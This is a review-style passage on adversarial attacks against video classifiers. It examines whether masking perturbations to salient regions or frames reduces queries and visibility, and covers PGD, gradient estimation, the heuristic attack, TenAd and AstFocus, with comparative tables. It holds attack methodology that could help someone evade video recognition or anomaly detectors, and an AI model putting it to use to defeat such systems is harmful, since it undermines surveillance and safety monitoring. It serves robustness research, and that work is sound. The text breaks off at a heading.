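# Localising adversarial perturbations to salient regions of video classifiers

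## What does it mean to localise an adversarial perturbation in a video?

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that causes a machine-learning model to make a mistake. Researchers first studied these perturbations in still images, where changing each pixel by an unnoticeable amount can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Video classifiers, the models that name the action or event in a clip, have the same weakness. *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification* (Kinfu and Vidal, 2022) reports an attack that reduced a network's accuracy from 92.3% on clean test videos to around 2%.

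A localised perturbation changes only a chosen part of a video, for instance the body of a runner in the ten frames where the stride is clearest, whereas a dense perturbation may alter every pixel of every frame. Localising is appealing because a classifier's prediction may depend mostly on a few regions, in which case changes elsewhere would have little effect on it.

### From clip to label

The network receives a clip as a block of numbers, with three colour values for each pixel in T frames that are H pixels high and W pixels wide. In *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks*, Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014) trained their network C3D on clips of 16 frames at 112 × 112 pixels, so each clip holds 602,112 numbers. The network processes longer videos in pieces. Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) describe the usual steps in *VCR-Bench*, a benchmark of video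 classifiers under attack. Software samples one or more clips from the video, then resizes, crops and normalises the frames. The network scores every possible label for each clip, and a final step, often an average, merges the clip scores into one label for the video.

Networks differ in how they handle time:

- **Frame-by-frame networks with a recurrent layer.** The long-term recurrent convolutional network (LRCN) of Donahue, Hendricks and colleagues (2014), in *Long-term Recurrent Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition and Description*, runs an image network on each frame, feeds the results in order to a layer that carries a memory forward, and averages the label probabilities over the frames.
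- **3D convolution.** C3D slides small filters over height, width and time together, whereas a 2D convolution over a stack of frames outputs a single flat image and loses the time order at once.
- **Video transformers.** These cut the clip into patches and combine them by attention, a learned weighting of patches against one another across space and time.

The newer designs are more accurate on clean videos but no more resistant to attack. In the VCR-Bench results, UniFormerV2 has the highest clean accuracy, 86.73%, and attacks succeed on an average of 68.89% of the videos it had classified correctly. TSN, a much older network, has a clean accuracy of 67.84% and an average attack success rate of 58.41%.

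### The masked optimisation problem

Write x for the video, y for its correct label, F for the classifier and L for the loss, a number that grows as the output of F moves away from y. A dense attack looks for a change δ that solves

maximise L(F(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The constraint means that no pixel value in the video may change by more than ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, define it more generally as the set of perturbations the attacker is allowed to make. The size bound is a rough proxy for whether the perturbed video looks the same to a person. Plinskiy and colleagues set ε to 8/255 for gradient-based attacks, which is eight steps on the usual 0–255 brightness scale.

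Localising the attack adds a mask M, an array of ones and zeros with the same shape as the video:

maximise L(F(x + M ⊙ δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Wherever M is 0, the pixel keeps its original value. A mask can switch off whole frames (temporal sparsity), parts of frames (spatial sparsity), or both. Nothing in the formula requires the ones to sit on anything important. Kinfu and Vidal describe one masked attack on a randomly placed patch and another on the border of the frame.

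A masked perturbation is also a valid dense perturbation, with zeros outside the mask. So at the same ε, the best localised perturbation cannot raise the loss more than the best dense one. If a localised attack does better in an experiment at equal ε, the dense search stopped short of its optimum. Searches do stop short in practice, particularly when the attacker has no gradients, and a good mask could help when they do. If ε was not equal, the localised attack may have done better because it made bigger changes to fewer pixels.

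Some attacks instead require a wrong label and minimise the size of the change needed to produce it. *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2019) takes this approach. Success rates are then at or near 100% for every method, so the methods are compared on how large the change is and how much work it took to find.

### Projected gradient descent

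The standard way to attack within a fixed bound is projected gradient descent (PGD). With a mask it runs as follows.

1. Pass the current video through the classifier and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. The sign of the gradient gives the direction in which a nudge raises the loss.
2. Move every value inside the mask by a fixed step α in that direction. Leave the rest alone.
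3. Project: wherever the total change exceeds ε, clip it back to ε, and keep all values in the valid range for pixels.
4. Repeat until the label flips or the allotted number of steps runs out.

If a pixel has value 120 and the bound is 8, it ends between 112 and 128 no matter how many steps the attack runs. If the pixel is outside the mask, it ends at 120. This version is untargeted because any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack must force one chosen wrong label, so it steps in the direction that lowers the loss for that label.

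PGD works reliably on small images. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. PGD is harder to tune on video. Kinfu and Vidal found that only a narrow range of step sizes produced the strongest attack, that the best step size grew with the bound (roughly α = 0.2(ε + 1)), and that a step size below this range gave a very weak attack. A dense baseline with a poorly chosen step size could therefore lose to a localised attack because of the step size rather than the mask.

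The same procedure is central to adversarial training, the most common defence. At each training step, PGD perturbs the examples to raise the loss, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed examples.

### Attacks without gradients

PGD as described is a white-box attack, because it needs the model's gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, and each output requires a query, meaning one call to the model. The number of queries needed depends heavily on how much information each output contains. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) ran targeted attacks on an image classifier. The median attack took 11,550 queries when the attacker saw the probabilities of all classes, 49,624 with only the top label and its probability, and 2.7 million with the top label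 alone. The black-box video attacks discussed here mostly assume that the attacker sees only the top label and its probability.

Without gradients the attacker has to estimate them. The usual recipe, which goes by the name of natural evolution strategies (NES), draws a random noise pattern u the size of the input, queries the model once at x + σu and once at x − σu for a small σ, and compares the two probabilities of the label in question. If adding the noise raised the probability and subtracting it lowered it, then u points partly along the gradient, and it enters the estimate with a positive weight. Averaging over n patterns gives

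ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) Σ uᵢ [P(y | x + σuᵢ) − P(y | x − σuᵢ)],

and PGD then proceeds with ĝ in place of the true gradient.

A random direction in 602,112 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so each pair of queries yields very little information about it and n has to be large. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) estimates that black-box attacks on video generally require about a hundred times the resources of those on images. Localisation could plausibly help, because if the noise is confined to masked pixels, the attacker has fewer unknowns to estimate and can use a smaller n. The attack in *Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos* (Wei, Wang and Yan, 2023) is based on this reasoning.

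An attack can also reduce the number of unknowns without a mask. Jiang and colleagues took a rough perturbation for each frame from an ordinary image network, divided it into patches, and used queries only to find one weight per patch, so the perturbation still covered the whole frame. Their targeted attacks succeeded more than 93% of the time with an average of 34,000 to 84,000 queries, about as many as black-box attacks on images needed at the time. So when a localised attack uses fewer queries than a naive dense one, the saving may come mostly from the smaller search space rather than the mask's location. Testing this requires a control, such as a random mask of the same size.

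### Three senses of "salient"

The literature usually describes the masked area as the salient region. That word covers at least three different things:

- **What stands out to a viewer.** Visual saliency methods look for unusual-looking parts of a frame. They work from the pixels alone, so the map is the same whichever classifier is under attack.
- **What is foreground.** These are the people and objects, as opposed to the scene behind them. An object detector finds them, or a cruder score of how object-like a patch looks.
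- **What the classifier relies on.** This is a property of one particular model. Methods such as Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with the internal activations of the network, map the areas that raised the score of a label.

In a clip of a diver with a bright advertising board behind the pool, the board catches the eye and the diver is the foreground, but a network that has learned to associate blue water with diving may rely heavily on the pool. Masks based on these three senses of salience would barely overlap. In a clip of a lone gymnast on a plain mat, the masks might nearly coincide, which is probably why treating the senses as interchangeable seems harmless.

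Some papers equate a video's foreground with the regions that most influence a classifier. Wei and colleagues (2019) compute visual saliency, treat salient regions as usually being the foreground, and consider it intuitive that these regions contribute most to the classification. In the 2023 attack, Wei and colleagues reward the choice of object-like patches because, they say, video models predict mainly from objects such as people and cars. A second reward tracks how far the attacked model's confidence shifts towards a wrong label, so the final regions depend partly on that model. In the defence *FrameShield*, Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025) apply Grad-CAM to a separate image network and call the highlighted regions foreground, although strictly they are the regions that network responds to.

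Even an accurate map of what a classifier relies on shows only where the evidence for the current label is. The easiest place to add evidence for a different label could be elsewhere in the frame. In a targeted attack there is little reason to expect the two places to match, so the map is not enough to decide where to attack.

### Perturbations and training distortions

A reader skimming FrameShield could also mistake its localised training distortion for an adversarial perturbation. FrameShield heavily edits one region of a normal video and trains on the result as a pseudo-anomaly, a made-up example of something abnormal. The edits are chosen at random from a fixed set of harsh ones, without using the gradients of the detector being trained. They are meant to be obvious and to change the true label from normal to abnormal. An adversarial perturbation is optimised against a model, stays small,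 and leaves the true label unchanged, since a person still sees the same diver.

Adversarial training therefore teaches a model to ignore a change, while training on pseudo-anomalies teaches it to react to one. FrameShield uses both, and the adversarial perturbations in its training are dense. Any benefit it shows from picking a region is thus evidence about where to distort training videos, not about where an attacker should place a perturbation.

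### Measuring an attack

The fooling rate is the share of attacked videos that the model misclassifies or, in a targeted attack, assigns the attacker's chosen label. It is meaningful only when measured on videos that the model classified correctly before the attack.

The size of the change has two common measures. Mean absolute perturbation (MAP) averages the absolute change per pixel over the entire video, on the 0–255 scale. MAP* averages over the masked pixels only. Sparsity S is the share of the video that the attack leaves untouched,

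S = 1 − (1/T) Σ φₜ,

where φₜ is the fraction of frame t inside the mask. Suppose an attack on a 16-frame clip selects 12 frames and masks each to 60% of its area. The mean share is 12 × 0.6 / 16 = 0.45, so S = 55%. For a clip of the C3D size, the attacker now searches over about 271,000 numbers where a dense attack has 602,112.

S does not measure how the untouched part of the video is distributed. An attack can reach an S of 55% by covering 45% of each of the 16 frames, which gives no temporal sparsity, or by covering 90% of eight frames and leaving the other eight untouched.

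For a single video whose perturbation is zero outside the mask, MAP equals (1 − S) times MAP*. With S at 55%, a MAP* of 6 gives a MAP of 2.7. A localised attack can therefore have a low MAP while making a fairly strong change where people are likely to be looking, so MAP* is the better measure of visibility. Averages over a test set need not satisfy this equation. In the 2019 results of Wei and colleagues for untargeted attacks on C3D, a sparsity of 54.33% and a MAP* of 5.52 would imply a MAP of 2.52, but the reported value is 3.03.

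Counting conventions also differ. The 2019 paper gives the median number of queries, and the 2023 paper gives the average. Wei and colleagues also note that earlier work, including the 2019 paper, computed perturbation size and queries over successful attacks only, whereas they include failures. Under the older convention, an attack that fails on difficult videos appears to need few queries, because the queries it used on those videos aren't counted. These differences alone make figures from different papers hard to compare, and the papers also differ in models and bounds.

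### Datasets, and a second task

Nearly all the evidence on attacks comes from three datasets of short clips of human actions. UCF-101 has 13,320 videos in 101 classes. HMDB-51 has about 7,000 clips in 51 classes. Kinetics-400 has 400 classes with at least 400 clips each.

Attack experiments use only a small fraction of this material because attacking one video can take thousands of queries. Wei and colleagues tested on 100 videos from UCF-101, 50 from HMDB-51 and 400 from Kinetics-400, and the main VCR-Bench experiments use 100 Kinetics videos. With 100 videos and a true fooling rate of 90%, the measured rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, so small gaps between methods are weak evidence of a real difference.

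Work on defences draws largely on a different task, video anomaly detection, in which a model scores how abnormal each frame of surveillance-style footage is. Many detectors learn from labels that mark only whether a whole video contains an anomaly, but they must still score individual frames at test time. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Random scoring gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. An attacker raises the scores of normal frames and lowers those of abnormal ones, and can push AUROC well below 50%, so that abnormal frames usually score lower than normal ones. A 20-point drop in AUROC is not equivalent to a 20% fooling rate, because AUROC depends on the order of frame scores, while a fooling rate counts flipped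 labels.

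## Does confining an attack to salient regions make it more effective?

At an equal per-pixel bound, the best masked attack cannot beat the best dense one, so any benefit from localising must come from needing fewer queries, making a less visible change, or better fooling models the attacker never queried (transfer). The video evidence mostly concerns queries and visibility. In the untargeted experiments of Wei and colleagues, combining a saliency mask with key frames cut the median number of queries by 27% to 32%. It is much less clear that the saliency map caused this reduction, since the experiments did not include a random mask of the same area.

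### What a mask costs at a fixed bound

For small perturbations the cost has a simple formula. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that the best perturbation of size ε raises the loss by ε times what mathematicians call the dual norm of the gradient. Under a per-pixel bound, the dual norm is just the sum of absolute values:

largest rise in loss ≈ ε Σ |gᵢ|,

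where gᵢ is the gradient for the i-th number in the video. The attacker moves every number by the full ε in whichever direction helps, and number i contributes ε|gᵢ|. With a mask, the sum runs only over the numbers inside it. A region that holds half of the total absolute gradient therefore gives half the rise in loss.

Suppose the salient region covers 20% of the pixels and holds half of the absolute gradient. An attack confined to that region has to double its bound to match the effect of a dense attack, which perturbs every pixel. The change per masked pixel (MAP*) then doubles, while the average over the whole video (MAP) falls to 0.2 × 2 = 40% of its dense value. A random mask of the same area would hold about 20% of the absolute gradient, so it would need five times the bound, and MAP would equal its dense value. In this idealised case, where the attacker finds the best perturbation,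 a mask lowers MAP only if its share of the absolute gradient is larger than its share of the pixels.

### When a mask saves queries

A mask in a black-box attack discards part of the gradient. The usual argument for masking, that fewer unknowns need fewer queries, does not account for this loss.

Say the attacker draws n random noise patterns over a video of D numbers, with n far smaller than D, and then moves a fixed Euclidean distance η along the estimated gradient. (Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared changes.) The estimate can only capture the part of the true gradient g that lies in the span of the n patterns, so its cosine with g is about √(n/D), and the step raises the loss by about

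η ‖g‖ √(n/D).

Now confine the noise to a mask that contains a share a of the pixels and a share c of the squared gradient. The attacker has only aD numbers to estimate and does so more accurately, but the gradient inside the mask has length √c ‖g‖. The step raises the loss by about

η √c ‖g‖ √(n/(aD)),

which is √(c/a) times the dense figure. A mask with 45% of the pixels and 70% of the squared gradient gives about 25% more progress per step. A random mask has c ≈ a, so the better estimate and the lost gradient cancel and the attacker gains nothing. A mask on a region that the model mostly ignores makes the search slower than no mask at all.

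*QEBA* (2020), an attack on image classifiers, uses a theorem of the same form that applies to any subspace of directions, including one defined by a mask. The expected cosine increases with the portion of the gradient that the subspace contains, and a randomly chosen subspace does not improve it. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels and 100 queries, the theorem gives a cosine of around 0.02 without a subspace. For a C3D clip of 602,112 numbers and 20 noise patterns, the approximation above gives about 0.006, so even a modest gain in c/a would be useful.

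The result depends on the type of step. PGD moves each pixel by a fixed amount, so a masked step is shorter because it changes fewer pixels. With noisy estimates, the masked step makes √c times as much progress as the dense step, and √c never exceeds one. An attacker can compensate with larger steps as long as the bound allows them. The derivation also treats the loss as nearly linear and ignores stopping rules, which matter a lot in the experiments.

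### How the heuristic attack works

Wei and colleagues built the saliency-masked video attack that later papers call the heuristic attack and use as a baseline. It extends Opt-attack, an image attack that searches for the direction in which the smallest change to the image flips its label.

1. Take a video x̂ from another class (the target class, if the attack is targeted) and use the difference x̂ − x as the starting direction. Moving far enough along it changes the label.
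2. Compute a saliency map for each frame with the spectral-residual method, which needs only the pixels of the frame. The parameter φ sets the share of the frame that the mask leaves open, and φ = 1 opens the whole frame.
3. Rank the frames. For each frame in turn, apply the difference to all the other frames and query the model. If the wrong label survives with high probability, the omitted frame matters little.
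4. Drop frames from the perturbation, least important first. The algorithm accepts a smaller set of frames if the label stays wrong and MAP stays below a threshold ω. Above the threshold, it accepts a set only if MAP improves.
5. Refine the direction. Let g(θ) be the distance to the label change along direction θ. The attack estimates the slope of g from 20 random Gaussian vectors, moves θ against the slope, and repeats.

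Step 5 uses the most queries, because each value of g needs its own search with many queries. The text by Wei and colleagues restricts the perturbation to the mask, but their pseudo-code applies the mask only to the starting direction and draws the random vectors at the full size of the video, so it is unclear which the software does. If it samples over the full video and masks afterwards, masking doesn't make the estimates more accurate, and any reduction in queries must come from the starting point or from stopping earlier.

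### Queries and perturbation size

The main comparison is between the dense Opt-attack, a variant that uses only key frames, and the full method, which uses key frames and salient regions. All three reach a fooling rate of 100%. For untargeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101, the median number of queries is 17,997.5 for the dense attack, 16,292 with key frames only and 12,940 with the full method. From the dense attack to the full method, MAP falls from 4.25 to 3.03, while MAP* rises from 4.25 to 5.52. The other settings look similar in untargeted queries but quite different in perturbation size. Each cell below gives the value for the dense attack, then the full method, and the percentages are calculated from the published medians.

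| Model and dataset | Untargeted queries | Untargeted MAP | Targeted queries | Targeted MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 17,997.5 → 12,940 (−28.1%) | 4.25 → 3.03 | 207,944.5 → 167,217 (−19.6%) | 9.09 → 10.86 |
| LRCN, UCF-101 | 12,359.5 → 8,421.5 (−31.9%) | 1.83 → 1.84 | 445,279 → 399,655 (−10.2%) | 13.48 → 11.21 |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | 14,509.5 → 10,616 (−26.8%) | 2.89 → 2.38 | 205,286.5 → 144,917.5 (−29.4%) | 6.57 → 9.61 |
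| LRCN, HMDB-51 | 18,655 → 13,311.5 (−28.6%) | 2.76 → 1.54 | 224,414 → 206,120 (−8.2%) | 3.86 → 12.80 |

The abstract claims a reduction of more than 28% on both datasets for untargeted attacks. C3D on HMDB-51 falls slightly short of that.

Key-frame selection alone does not reliably reduce the number of queries. In the untargeted attacks, it reduced queries by between 7% and 18% in three settings but increased them by 19% in the fourth (LRCN on UCF-101). In the targeted attacks, it increased queries in three of the four settings, by about half in two of them. Ranking and dropping frames used around 12% of all queries in the untargeted attacks and 39.75% in the targeted ones.

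Comparing the full method with the key-frames-only variant gives the cleanest estimate of what the spatial mask adds, since both run the frame search. Adding the mask lowered the median in all eight settings, by 13% to 47%, which is the paper's best support for spatial localisation.

### Varying the size of the salient region

Wei and colleagues chose φ by running untargeted attacks on C3D with 30 UCF-101 videos. Every row below uses key frames, including the φ = 1 baseline, which has no spatial mask. The last column is calculated from the φ = 1 row.

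| φ | Share of video open to change | Fooling rate | Median queries | MAP | MAP* | MAP expected at equal Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 74.8% | 100% | 16,085 | 3.69 | 3.97 | 3.69 |
| 0.8 | 59.7% | 100% | 13,845 | 3.45 | 4.63 | 3.29 |
| 0.6 | 45.8% | 100% | 14,125 | 3.22 | 5.76 | 2.88 |
| 0.4 | 31.2% | 100% | 12,336 | 2.63 | 7.02 | 2.38 |
| 0.2 | 15.0% | 90% | 8,770 | 1.59 | 8.72 | 1.65 |

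At φ = 0.6, the value chosen for the untargeted experiments, queries fall by 12.2% and MAP by 12.7%. The paper's text gives 22.17% and 25.79%, but no pair of rows in its table produces those figures. At φ = 0.2, queries fall by 45.5%, but the attack fails on three of the 30 videos and the change per masked pixel more than doubles. The number of queries doesn't fall steadily as φ decreases, since φ = 0.8 needs fewer than φ = 0.6. Differences of a few per cent therefore probably mean nothing with this few videos.

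The fall in MAP is weak evidence that the masks improved the attack, because the attack minimises the perturbation's Euclidean length rather than MAP. Packing the same Euclidean length into a quarter of the pixels doubles the change at each pixel and halves the average over the video. MAP therefore shrinks with the square root of the open area even if the search has not improved. The last column gives the MAP predicted by this rule, assuming that the changes have a similar distribution inside every mask. The actual values are within 12% of the predictions, and three of the four are higher. The masks therefore left the perturbation's Euclidean length about the same.

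The masked search still uses fewer queries at roughly constant length. According to the √(c/a) argument, a random mask shouldn't produce this saving, so these numbers are weak evidence that the salient regions hold a disproportionate share of the gradient. The evidence is weak because the argument assumes that masked and dense searches stop for the same reason.

### Targeted attacks and early stopping

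In the targeted experiments, confining the attack to salient regions probably doesn't make it more effective. MAP grew in three of the four settings. On LRCN with HMDB-51, the full method used 8% fewer queries than the dense attack, but its MAP was 3.3 times as large. On C3D, reducing φ from 1 to 0.2 likewise cut the median number of queries from 323,615 to 142,253.5 but raised MAP from 8.53 to 11.77 and MAP* from 11.13 to 17.70.

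Wei and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the salient regions of the clean video may contribute little to classifying the target class. The other is that sparse directions lead the targeted search into local optima, where it stops updating the direction early.

The second explanation undermines the query figures, because a search that stops early uses few queries whatever the quality of its mask. A dense attack that accepted an equally large perturbation could also have stopped early. The same may happen in the untargeted attacks, where it would be harder to notice because MAP falls automatically as the open area shrinks.

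Two additions to the experiment would settle most of this. The first is to test two control masks with the same area as the salient region, one random and one on the background. The second is to count the queries each attack needs to reach the same perturbation size.

An attack that starts from a second video can also use a mask that doesn't depend on salience. For images, *Guessing Smart* (2018) proposes a mask that reflects both classes, with larger steps where the current adversarial image differs more from the original.

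### Saliency with sign-only estimates

Wang, Sha and Yang partly fix both problems in *Reinforcement Learning Based Sparse Black-box Adversarial Attack on Video Recognition Models* (2021). Their targeted mask combines the salient regions of the clean video with those of a video from the target class. Their untargeted attacks also all stop at a perturbation size (MAP) of 3, and their targeted attacks at 9, unless they reach 1,000 iterations first. They score salience by how much a patch differs from its surroundings, set φ to 0.6, and let a trained agent choose the frames.

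The larger change is in how the attack estimates the slope. Opt-attack measures the distance to the label change for each nudged direction, which takes a whole search. Wang and colleagues use Sign-OPT, a later version that checks only whether the nudged direction still fools the model at the current distance. The result is a single plus or minus, at a cost of one query. Because they also ran Sign-OPT without any mask, it is possible to separate its contribution from that of sparsity. These are the mean queries for untargeted attacks:

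| Model and dataset | Dense Opt-attack | Dense Sign-OPT | Sign-OPT with saliency and learned frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 54,313.7 | 13,305.7 | 4,172.9 |
| LRCN, UCF-101 | 12,011.7 | 4,945.1 | 2,201.5 |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | 21,328.3 | 4,273.7 | 2,636.6 |
| LRCN, HMDB-51 | 24,857.0 | 4,457.9 | 2,703.6 |

Without a mask, switching to signs cut the number of queries by 59% to 82%. Adding sparsity then cut the remaining queries by 38% to 69%. In the targeted attacks, switching to signs cut queries by 40% to 85% and sparsity cut them by a further 34% to 59%, so a mask that takes the target class into account seems to avoid the worst of the earlier targeted results.

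It is unknown how much of the second saving comes from saliency, because no version of the attack uses saliency without the learned frames. The counts also leave out the queries used to train the agent, which average 17,600.5 for untargeted attacks and 30,052.2 for targeted ones. An attacker would need to spread these training queries over several videos.

Stopping at equal MAP also favours the sparse attack, because it makes the stopping criterion easier for that attack to meet. On C3D with UCF-101, its untargeted perturbations leave 69.63% of the video untouched and end at a MAP of 2.43, against 2.91 for dense Sign-OPT. Pixels in the remaining 30% change by about 8 brightness steps on average, compared with about 3 for the dense attack. By the square-root rule, the sparse perturbation has a Euclidean norm roughly 1.5 times as large. The lower MAP is still a gain for an attacker who cares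 about that measure.

On 20 validation videos, Wang and colleagues found that both large and small values of φ led to more queries and a larger MAP than intermediate values. When φ was below 0.3, the masked starting difference usually failed to fool the model, so frame selection could not proceed.

Their rerun of the heuristic attack probably had no saliency mask. Its untargeted perturbations left 15% to 20% of the video untouched, whereas in the original experiments the key-frames-only variant left 17% to 27% untouched and the full method left 47% to 62%. The rerun needed more queries than dense Opt-attack in three of the four untargeted settings and in all four targeted ones. If it had no mask, this confirms that the frame search takes many queries, but it doesn't show whether confining the attack to salient regions helps.

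### Fewer unknowns without saliency

*TenAd* (Haghjooei and Rezghi, 2025) reduces the number of values the attacker must search over without confining the attack to a region. It builds the perturbation from four lists of numbers, one each for width, height, colour and time. The change at any point is the product of the corresponding entries, one from each list. For a C3D clip the lists have 112, 112, 3 and 16 entries, so the attacker searches over 243 numbers instead of 602,112. Every pixel of every frame can change, but all frames share one spatial pattern, and only its strength and sign vary over time.

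In a comparison on C3D with UCF-101, TenAd needed 22.47 queries on average and fooled the model on 98.10% of the videos, while the heuristic attack needed 53,596.4 queries and fooled it on 97.50%. On HMDB-51, TenAd needed 22.36 queries and the heuristic attack needed 5,947.9. If these results hold up, a compact description of a full-frame perturbation reduces the number of queries far more than any saliency mask has.

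There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of the gap. Each evaluation of the distance g takes a binary search, so 22 queries allow very few evaluations, and the optimiser can hardly have done much. The starting pattern probably already fooled C3D in most cases, and Haghjooei and Rezghi do suggest starting from the dominant components of the video itself. Their heuristic baseline is also erratic. It takes nine times as many queries on one dataset as on the other, whereas the original medians for C3D differ by about a fifth.

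The perturbations aren't obviously smaller or larger than before. On UCF-101, TenAd changes each pixel by 4.29 on average, against 6.01 per perturbed pixel for the heuristic attack (both listed in the paper as MAP*). The paper's MAP column is 16 times as large for attacks on all 16 frames, apparently because it sums over the frames, so it is not comparable with the MAP of Wei and colleagues.

TenAd fits the earlier derivation if one reads "share of the gradient" broadly. A small search space is useful when it contains directions that the model is sensitive to. C3D seems to be sensitive to smooth patterns that cover the whole frame, and a mask excludes them.

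### Evidence from still images

Image research has come closer to the missing control. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Attack*, attacked Inception v3, a standard image classifier, on photographs from the ImageNet dataset. Their method finds the main object with a separate network that sees only the image, and divides the image into blocks. It tries adding and subtracting the full ε on each block inside the object, then splits the most influential blocks into smaller ones and repeats. On 1,000 images they ran the same search in the salient region, in the rest of the image, and in the whole image:

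| Where the search may change pixels | Mean queries | Success rate | Visible distortion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salient region | 1,958 | 93.6% | 12.88 |
| Non-salient region | 3,128 | 78.2% | 21.58 |
| Whole image | 2,563 | 95.5% | 16.35 |

The whole-image search has the highest success rate, as expected from the subset argument. The salient search takes less computation and produces less visible perturbations, but succeeds slightly less often. In the paper's main experiment, the salient region covers about 35% of the pixels on average. The background search therefore had nearly twice as much area to perturb and still did worse than the salient search, so location clearly matters for this classifier.

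However, any mask would provide part of the saving over a whole-image search. A first pass over a 256 × 256 image in blocks of 16 × 16 pixels covers 256 blocks at two queries each. Restricting it to 35% of the image saves about 330 queries, roughly half of the 605-query gap. Dai and colleagues also note that the salient and whole-image searches end with almost the same perturbations. The search finds the sensitive spots even without the saliency map, which mainly reduces the time spent searching elsewhere.

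Adding the mask to two existing attacks without changing ε made the perturbations less visible but lowered the success rate, especially when queries were limited. With a budget of 3,000 queries, the success rate of Square Attack fell from 98.3% to 87.5%, and that of Parsimonious Attack from 92.4% to 88.9%. With 30,000 queries, the gaps shrank to 3.4 and 0.6 percentage points. Visible distortion dropped in both cases, from about 57 to 38 for Square Attack.

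Other image results are mixed. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) trains a network to produce perturbations for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images, and varies how much of the image the network may change during training. Attacks on larger regions succeeded more often and needed fewer queries, while those limited to a quarter of the image or less did much worse on both measures. By contrast, *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization* (2021) describes an earlier test in which changing the foreground fooled a classifier and changing the background did not, but it gives no figures.

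ImageNet labels mostly name the object in the picture, so the object is an obvious place to attack. Action labels such as diving or archery also depend on the setting and on movement across frames, so a video classifier may be sensitive to regions well beyond the person on screen.

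## Do attacks gain by learning which regions and frames to change?

A visual saliency map does not depend on the classifier under attack. A black-box attacker queries the model anyway, so the model's responses could also help it choose regions. AstFocus, the best-tested attack of this kind, needs far fewer queries than the heuristic attack with its fixed saliency mask. But in the one experiment with a random control, most of the reduction in queries relative to a dense attack came from perturbing a small, moving part of the video, wherever that part was. Regions learned from the model's responses alone did worse than random ones.

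### How AstFocus picks frames and patches

AstFocus, a 2023 attack by Wei and colleagues, adds two small networks to a black-box PGD attack to select where each step may change the video. Before each step, one network selects the key frames. The other selects a square patch in each frame from a grid of overlapping candidates, using the previous frame's patch to keep the movement smooth. The attack estimates the gradient only inside the selected patches, takes a step and queries the model. If the label has not flipped, the attack updates both networks and selects frames and patches again.

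The networks (the "agents") learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. They share one reward for the attack's progress. Let P(y) be the model's confidence in the correct label and P(y′) its confidence in the strongest rival, or in the target label if the attack is targeted. Progress is measured by

V = exp(P(y′) − P(y)),

which passes 1 when the rival overtakes the correct label. The reward is the relative change in V over one step. Learning from it takes almost no extra queries, because the attack has to check the label after each step anyway. However, it requires the confidence of the second-ranked label, whereas Wei and colleagues describe an attacker who sees only the top label and its confidence.

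The remaining rewards do not involve the attacked model. The patch agent earns a reward for choosing patches that look like objects according to Edge Boxes, which scores how well the edges in a box outline a whole object. The frame agent earns one reward for staying close to a preset number of frames and another for choosing frames that represent the whole video well. AstFocus is therefore only partly a learned alternative to fixed saliency, since its designers built their ideas about important regions into the rewards.

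### Comparison with fixed saliency

Wei and colleagues attacked four convolutional networks (C3D, TSN, TSM and SlowFast) on UCF-101, HMDB-51 and Kinetics-400, with a limit of 15,000 queries per video for untargeted attacks. Across the twelve combinations of network and dataset, AstFocus fooled the model on 90% to 100% of videos and needed 851 to 4,224 queries on average. The heuristic attack fooled it on 30% to 58% and needed 9,094 to 14,160. The table gives mean queries and fooling rates for untargeted attacks on UCF-101.

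| Model | Heuristic attack (saliency mask) | Saliency mask, learned frames | Dense attack with patch weights | AstFocus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSM | 10,657 (40%) | 4,898 (87%) | 2,803 (84%) | 1,138 (96%) |
| TSN | 9,135 (51%) | 3,504 (93%) | 2,450 (84%) | 2,015 (99%) |
| C3D | 14,160 (30%) | 6,568 (68%) | 4,890 (75%) | 4,224 (90%) |
| SlowFast | 12,776 (34%) | 4,563 (85%) | 4,089 (77%) | 1,435 (93%) |

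AstFocus succeeded on 74% to 100% of videos in targeted attacks limited to 30,000 queries. The heuristic attack exceeded that limit in every setting.

Learning the region accounts for only part of the gap between these two attacks, because they also search in different ways. The heuristic attack needs a separate search for each distance it measures, so it can measure few distances within the limit of 15,000 queries.

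Wang, Sha and Yang's 2021 attack is a closer comparison, because it learns the frames but takes the regions from saliency maps. It used 1.5 to 5.6 times as many queries as AstFocus in the untargeted tests. But it also estimates gradients differently, and Wei and colleagues had to write their own version because no code was available.

The dense attack in the table is the 2019 patch-weight attack of Jiang, Ma and colleagues. It used fewer queries than the attack with saliency masks and learned frames in 11 of the 12 untargeted settings, but had a higher fooling rate in only four. AstFocus used fewer queries than the dense attack in every setting, but by less than 20% in five of them. On TSN with HMDB-51 the saving was 7%, below the 10% minimum claimed in the AstFocus paper.

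AstFocus's advantage is clearer in perturbation size, with a MAP of 3.3 to 4.3 against 5.6 to 6.8 for the dense attack. Part of this gap follows automatically from changing fewer pixels, and the paper does not report MAP*, the change per perturbed pixel. The patches also move from step to step, so the final perturbation combines overlapping patches and can cover much more of the frame than a single patch.

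### How much of the gain comes from learning?

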